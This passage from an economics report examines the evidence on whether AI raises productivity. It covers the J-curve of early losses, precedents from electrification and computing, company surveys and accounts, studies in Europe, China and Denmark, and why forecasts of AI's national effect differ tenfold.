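The insurer that trained five handlers as supervisors made a complementary investment, meaning spending on the data, training or redesigned work that a technology needs before it pays off. Many companies haven't reached this stage. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies have given workers access to AI but haven't worked out what to do next.

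Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how investing in new ways of working can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. A company's accounts show a new warehouse as an asset, but when staff spend a year redesigning how they handle claims, the accounts usually show only their wages. The company seems to be producing less with the same number of people because the redesign isn't counted as output.

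Suppose a company has 100 employees and an annual output of $20 million. Five employees spend two years working on a redesign, then return to their usual work. From the third year, the new process makes everyone 6% more productive.

| Year | Employees on the redesign | Measured output per employee | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 1 | 5 | $190,000 | −$1.0m |
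| 2 | 5 | $190,000 | −$2.0m |
| 3 | 0 | $212,000 | −$0.8m |
| 4 | 0 | $212,000 | +$0.4m |

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly forming a J. The dip overstates the loss because the five employees were building an asset. The climb also overstates the gain, since measured productivity rises by 12% between the second and third years but the redesign improved it by only 6%.

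Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to US data on computer hardware and software. After counting the intangible investments that went with these, they estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official measures. Census Bureau data cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) suggest that early adopters of industrial AI also experienced a J-curve.

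The early loss in the J-curve is real for shareholders. The company in the example earns $2 million less in the first two years and recovers that money only if the redesign works.

### Electric motors and computers

The electric motor is the classic precedent. In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned overhead shafts that drove each machine by belt. Many factory owners first electrified by replacing the engine with one large motor and leaving everything else in place. This saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked.

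The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electricity did not bring American manufacturing its big increase in productivity until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

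Productivity gains were also slow to appear after companies began buying computers. Rogelberg reports that US productivity growth slowed from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, while companies were buying computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth then rose by 1.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2005, after many companies had reorganised their work around computers.

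These precedents show that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. They are weaker evidence that AI will do the same, because people remember electricity and computers for their success and rarely cite technologies that lowered productivity at first and never raised it later. The precedents also describe whole economies, which can benefit from a technology even when some of the companies that invested in it fail. Some factory owners who bought motors in 1900 went bankrupt long before the gains of the 1920s.

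AI could also pay off faster than electricity did. A company doesn't need a new building to reorganise its office work, and AI agents can do some of the reorganising. But new models arrive so often that a process designed around one may soon need redesigning.

### How to tell a J-curve from a failed project

An early dip is not evidence of a J-curve, because a project that will never pay off also begins with high costs and no gains. This makes the theory convenient for anyone who needs to explain a poor result. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which presents a method of estimating what companies could gain from AI, says of the ROI that "it is there, but delayed". The method assumes this delay, with costs in the first 12 to 18 months and value emerging over 24 to 42 months. Dumey (2026), in *AI won’t pay off for the S&P 493*, argues that the returns will come only when chief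 executives rebuild the work, a service that Dumey's employer sells.

Both may be right about many companies. A company can look for four signs that its own project is on a J-curve.

- The money is buying something that lasts, such as cleaner data, tested procedures or trained staff. If it all goes on licences and tokens, the company isn't building anything that would produce a later gain.
- Teams that started early do better than teams that started late. The company should compare them on the same date, when both have the same model, so that better AI can't explain the difference. The comparison is fairest if it chose the order by lottery.
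- The queue at the next step is getting shorter, or at least the company has started to add capacity there.
- Somebody can name the item in the accounts that will change, such as overtime, refunds or unfilled vacancies.

The software company in He and colleagues' study showed the second sign. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI and about 50% more as they gained experience with it. A trial that stopped after the first month would have missed most of the gain. But the developers who used AI most may have been improving faster anyway. The gain was also small and uncertain in code from before 2022, so more time might not have helped a company with mostly old code.

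Researchers want to make the same distinction for whole economies. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes tests for whether the gains at companies using AI dip first, level off, or come at the expense of rivals. So far Agyekum has tried the tests only on invented data, to check that they work.

A company can't wait for those results, so it needs a deadline. Suppose managers think there is a 50% chance that their project is on a J-curve. They agree that, if it is, there is an 80% chance that the cost per claim will have fallen in the earliest teams by month 12. If the project is a failure, there is a 20% chance that the cost will fall anyway. Month 12 arrives and the cost hasn't fallen. The chance that the project is on a J-curve is now

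(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

Spending another $500,000 on the project for a possible $2 million is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%. The managers should stop. If they had predicted no results before month 36, they would have learned nothing from the lack of results at month 12 and would have kept paying.

A customer-support tool should need only six months to a year to show a return. A year is also reasonable for coding tools, since the software company took ten months in unusually good conditions, with no limit on its AI spending. Redesigning a whole department may take two or three years to raise profit, which matches what most respondents told Deloitte, but errors, waiting times or the cost per case should start to improve within the first year in the first teams to be redesigned.

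Executives may want to extend the deadline because a better model is coming soon. The new model might well rescue the project, but a competitor that waited could buy the same model without paying for the earlier years. The early spending was worthwhile only if the company's data, training and redesigned work let it get more out of the new model than the competitor can.

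## What company results and national statistics show

If AI were making many companies more productive, their sales per employee would rise, and national productivity would eventually rise too. Economists have looked for both effects in surveys, company accounts and official statistics. Nearly all their data end before businesses began using AI agents widely in 2026, so the results mostly apply to chatbots and older kinds of AI.

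### A stronger survey of executives

*Firm Data on AI*, the survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, is more reliable than the surveys consultancies publish. Germany's central bank draws its sample from the official business register. The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England recruit executives by telephone and confirm their positions before adding them to a panel. Neither pays them, which removes a common reason to lie about one's job. In paid online surveys of specialised groups, impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents, according to research cited in the paper.

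The American and British executives also report their sales and employment regularly. The researchers checked ten years of these answers against national figures, and the two matched closely. Macquarie University runs the Australian part of the survey, and none of the organisers sells AI.

The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% said their firm used AI, which could mean machine learning or robots as well as chatbots, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and estimated an average gain of 0.29% across all firms. The 11% of firms that reported an effect account for all of that gain, so their average was about 0.29 / 0.11 = 2.6%.

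The true average could be higher, because the smallest gain executives could choose was "less than 5%". An executive whose firm had gained 0.3% might well have reported no effect. If every firm in the 89% that reported no effect had gained 0.3%, the average would be about 0.56%, which is still small for three years.

Executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by another 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected 2.3% and German ones 0.9%. Germany supplied about 2,500 of the firms, which lowered the average. Executives also expected to employ 0.7% fewer people, so about half of the predicted gain would come from a smaller workforce and half from higher output.

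These executives have been good at predicting their companies' sales and employment a year ahead. That is a reason to take their AI forecasts more seriously than those in a consultancy's survey, but they have almost no practice at forecasting the effects of AI agents.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results from a separate survey of American companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they found that AI had raised labour productivity, by amounts that varied between sectors. They surveyed 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, according to their summary for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The two surveys are consistent, because the average gain can be positive even when most firms report none.

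### Annual reports and profit margins

Company accounts are better evidence of performance than executives' opinions, but companies that use AI often differed from other companies before they adopted it. In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms were more likely to use AI if they were larger, paid higher wages or produced more per worker. Anyone who simply compared these firms with the rest would credit AI with advantages they already had.

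Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, compared each large American company's results with its own earlier ones, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. They collected the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual reports from 2016 to 2025. A language model scored each report from 1 (no evidence that the company used AI) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result.

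American law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, so they are more trustworthy than press releases. The scores still depend on what a company chooses to write. Amazon scored 1 from 2016 to 2018, when it already sold the Alexa voice assistant and used machine learning to recommend products. A company that gives all its staff a chatbot may also score low, because the researchers wanted to measure AI built into business processes.

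Outside the technology sector, companies that reached a score of 4 or 5 had no significant change in revenue per employee. Those still exploring or piloting AI had about 4% less revenue per employee than when they scored 1.

The results for profit look like a J-curve, an early dip followed by a gain. Outside the technology sector, net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at the pilot stage and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. For AI to have caused that gain, it would have had to roughly double the average company's margin, which was 12% in the study. Only 19 companies outside technology reached a score of 5, so a few that did well for other reasons could produce this result. The early dip was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for conditions in each sector each year.

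Profitable companies can afford more AI, so the profits may have come first. Yu and colleagues say that their results do not show cause and effect.

### A doubtful result for American banks

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that adopting generative AI cut American banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. Return on equity, which is annual profit divided by the owners' stake in the bank, averaged 10.8% in the data. The paper begins with 809 banks, but this estimate compares only ten that adopted AI with 36 that didn't.

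A bank counts as having adopted AI if it used one of a list of terms in a regulatory filing. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation", which a bank could write about without buying any generative AI.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. For a bank with $500 million of equity, 4.28 points is $21 million a year. A bank of that size is unlikely to have spent that much on generative AI in 2023, when the banks in the comparison first mentioned it.

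A more serious problem is that Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results show the adopters' return on equity was already about 3 points below the comparison banks' in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and it improved afterwards. Kikuchi suggests that the adopters were already paying to prepare for AI. For those that first mentioned it in early 2023, this would mean preparing for generative AI before ChatGPT's release. Another explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and hurt some banks more than others.

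The study is therefore very weak evidence that AI reduces banks' profits. It doesn't show that AI helps them either. Banks that mentioned AI had slightly higher returns in Kikuchi's wider sample, but that may be because better-run banks were quicker to mention it.

### Studies that found gains

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%. It uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and an unusual method to account for differences between adopters and other firms.

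Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* describes a study that matched European firms with American firms of similar size, sector and investment intensity. The researchers used the share of the matched American firms that had adopted AI to predict adoption by the European firms, then tested whether European firms with higher predicted adoption were more productive. This helps separate the effect of AI from that of good management, because a talented European manager may both adopt AI early and run a better firm, but can't influence how many similar American firms adopt it.

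This method doesn't remove trends that affect an industry in both America and Europe. If worldwide demand for medicines rises, American drug companies may invest more in AI while European ones sell more per worker. The method would then wrongly attribute the higher European sales to AI.

The paper attributes the 4% to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment or software. Some of the gain has to pay for that capital. If output per worker rises from €100,000 to €104,000 but the extra equipment costs €3,000 a year, only €1,000 is left. Workers at the adopting firms also earned higher wages, so the owners may have received much less than 4%.

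The gains were mainly at medium-sized and large firms. The paper finds that spending on software, data and training helped firms get more from AI. A small firm may struggle to afford all three.

In China, an online shopping platform made most of those investments for its sellers. It built AI into the software they already used to run their shops and charged them 99 yuan (about $14) a month after a free first month. The AI could write product descriptions, edit pictures, suggest suppliers and help with customer service. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* that adopting it raised monthly sales by 51.6% for sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

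The study measures adoption unusually well because the platform recorded every request sellers made to the AI. The data run from October 2023 to July 2025. The system mostly helped people with their work rather than running a shop by itself.

Sellers still chose whether and when to adopt AI. Barwick and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar seller that had not adopted it, but sellers with similar past sales can have different plans. A seller preparing a big promotion might start using AI in the same month and would have grown anyway. A second method designed to deal with this problem gave similar results, so such plans probably don't explain the whole gain.

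The study measures sales, not profit, but a much smaller increase in sales would still cover the fee. A seller with monthly sales of 50,000 yuan and a 10% profit margin would need 990 yuan of extra sales, or about 2%, to cover the 99-yuan fee. A 51.6% increase would bring in about 2,580 yuan of extra profit before the fee. These figures leave out any extra advertising and the seller's own time, although adopters spent less staff time on each order.

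According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, Tania Babina and colleagues measured AI investment at American firms by the share of employees who work on AI. Between 2018 and 2024, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more at firms where this share grew by one standard deviation more than average.

That is a large difference, about one percentage point a year, but a firm that was already growing that much faster than its rivals would show the same result even if its AI had no effect. Much of the period also came before ChatGPT, so the gains may come from older systems that specialists built, such as software for forecasting demand, and are little evidence that buying chatbot licences would have the same effect.

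### Pay and working hours in Denmark

AI could affect pay and hours before it shows up in profits. More productive workers might earn more, and companies that needed less labour might cut hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in occupations that AI chatbots could affect, and linked the answers to official employment records.

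Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and workers said the tools made them more productive, but neither earnings nor recorded hours changed noticeably. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out an effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

A later abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same result for the groups most likely to show large effects that an average could hide: intensive users, early adopters, workers who reported large gains and workplaces that had invested substantially. The result was also the same in occupations with flexible pay, so fixed wage agreements can't be the whole explanation.

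This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on Danish pay and hours by 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity, because employers may keep most of the benefit. If a worker produced 4% more and received a quarter of the gain, pay would rise by 1%, too little for the study to detect. The study did not measure profit.

Employers had started to create new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some workers who used chatbots had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings. These changes might eventually affect companies' results, but a company could also reorganise its work for years without benefiting.

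### How gains and null results can both be right

| Study | Period | How it identifies AI use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to January 2026 | Executives' answers | 89% report no effect on sales per employee |
| Yu and colleagues | 2016 to 2025 | Text of annual reports | No significant gain in revenue per employee |
| Kikuchi | 2018 to 2025 | Keywords in banks' filings | Return on equity 4.28 points lower |
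| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | Published January 2026 | Predicted from similar American firms | Labour productivity 4% higher |
| Barwick and colleagues | October 2023 to July 2025 | Records of sellers' AI requests | Monthly sales 51.6% higher |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Two years after ChatGPT's release | Surveys of workers | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |

Some of these results disagree less than they seem to. For companies outside technology with a score of 5, the 95% confidence interval in Yu and colleagues' study runs from about 7% less revenue per employee to about 8% more. The European gain of 4% falls within that range, so Yu and colleagues' failure to detect a gain doesn't show that there was none.

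A large improvement in one department can have little effect on a company's revenue per employee or its EBIT. If customer-support workers make up 10% of an insurer's staff and AI makes them 15% more productive, productivity across the company rises by only about 1.5%.

Revenue per employee can stay flat even when employees produce more, if competition lowers prices. If each employee of a translation agency completes 25% more documents but the price per document falls by 20%, revenue per employee is unchanged (1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00).

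It also matters whether a company can sell more. AI helped the Chinese sellers improve their listings and reach more customers, which led directly to more orders. A legal department that writes memos faster doesn't give its company anything extra to sell. The same technology could therefore raise sales sharply at a small online shop but have no visible effect at a large bank.

A study of adopters can find a gain even when total sales stay the same, because one company's gain can be another's loss. Barwick and colleagues looked for this and instead found more total sales, more new sellers and more new products in the product categories where buyers and sellers had the most trouble finding each other. Some of those sales could still have been taken from other websites or ordinary shops, which the platform's records don't cover.

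### US productivity growth

National statistics cover both AI adopters and the companies that lose sales to them. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that most of the increase came before the current advances in AI. They think AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it largely misses the recent spread of AI agents.

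The timing is good evidence that generative AI did not start the pickup in productivity growth, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed later. Growth might have slowed again after 2023 without AI, and the national figures alone can't show whether it would have.

Other causes are plausible. For example, Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate since 2021, and new firms often bring new ways of working. Economists would need to know how much such changes contributed before attributing the rest to AI.

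In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas is more optimistic about the national figures. Imas had written that they did not yet show AI's benefits, but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the productivity figures. Imas thought the new figures showed signs of gains from AI, though not conclusive ones. A revision can show that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but it cannot show what caused the growth.

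Jessen and co-authors compare industries instead, and find that those using more AI had faster productivity growth in recent years in both the United States and Europe. This comparison is more informative than a single national figure, because something that affected the whole economy equally can't explain a difference between industries. But industries such as software adopted AI early and were improving quickly anyway, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference.

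American executives put AI's contribution at less than 0.3% over three years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in national data, because ordinary revisions to productivity growth are often larger. The national figures therefore can't rule out the gains reported in company surveys, though gains of several per cent across the whole economy would be much easier to detect.

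Spending on AI also affects these statistics before it makes any customer more productive. A data centre adds to national output while it is being built, even if the companies that later rent its computers waste the money. Carollo and colleagues found that such investment has risen sharply and that AI developers now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These developers' high sales per employee can raise national productivity even if their customers gain nothing.

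### Why forecasts differ tenfold

Forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity rely mainly on models, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* points out, because there is still little data on what AI has added to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a simple model to forecast total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labour and equipment.

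The model starts from Hulten's theorem. If a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, national productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. For AI, this becomes

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost.

Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect about 20% of tasks, and that automating 23% of those will be worthwhile within ten years. Together these make up 4.6% of the economy's tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each, and labour is 53.5% of the total cost. The gain is

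0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66% over ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula in 2024. They used a range for several inputs, and their results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The last column below illustrates how moderately higher inputs can produce their median.

| Input | Acemoglu | Illustration |
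|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In the illustration, the first input is three times as high, the second about twice as high and the third one and a half times as high. Multiplied together, these differences make the forecast ten times as large. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take on, rather than how much it saves on each one.

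Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low. Yu and colleagues explain that it comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that most uses weren't worthwhile for a firm that had to build its own system. A company can now rent a language model for a few dollars and use it for hundreds of tasks. The 20% is also doubtful, because it relies on a 2023 judgement of what language models could do, and agents can now complete software projects that nobody would have given to a chatbot then.

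The 27% could be too high or too low. It is the average of the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% gain in the first version of the customer-support study. AI agents may save much more on some tasks, but gains in ordinary jobs have often been smaller.

The formula also assumes that the economy makes full use of whatever AI saves. If it used only 25% of those savings, Acemoglu's estimate would fall to about 0.17% and the illustration's to 1.7%.

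But the formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research, either of which could matter more than cheaper office work. Carollo and colleagues think AI already seems to be speeding up research and development, and they expect its effect on productivity to become large and lasting. Aghion and Bunel's second forecast, of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, allows for new products, but it assumes that AI will raise growth as much as electricity or computers did.

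Yotzov and colleagues cite several other forecasts. Dividing each by its number of years makes them easier to compare with the executives' own expectations.

| Forecast | Published figure | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | At most 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 0.2 points |
| Executives in four countries | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 points |
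| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 points a year | 0.7 points |
| American executives | 2.25% over three years | 0.75 points |
| Briggs and Kodnani, United States | 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 points |

The executives' figures and Briggs and Kodnani's are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so they would usually be higher than the others even if everyone agreed about AI. The gap is very large even after allowing for this. Over ten years, Acemoglu's forecast implies that the American economy would become less than 1% more productive, while Briggs and Kodnani's implies a rise of about 16% in output per worker.

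A company doesn't need to know which forecast is right before it buys an AI tool. Even Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI makes the tasks worth automating about 14% cheaper, since labour makes up 53.5% of their cost and AI saves 27% of that. The national gain is small because few tasks qualify. A company with many such tasks could earn a good return even if AI barely affects total productivity, while one with none could lose its whole investment during a boom.
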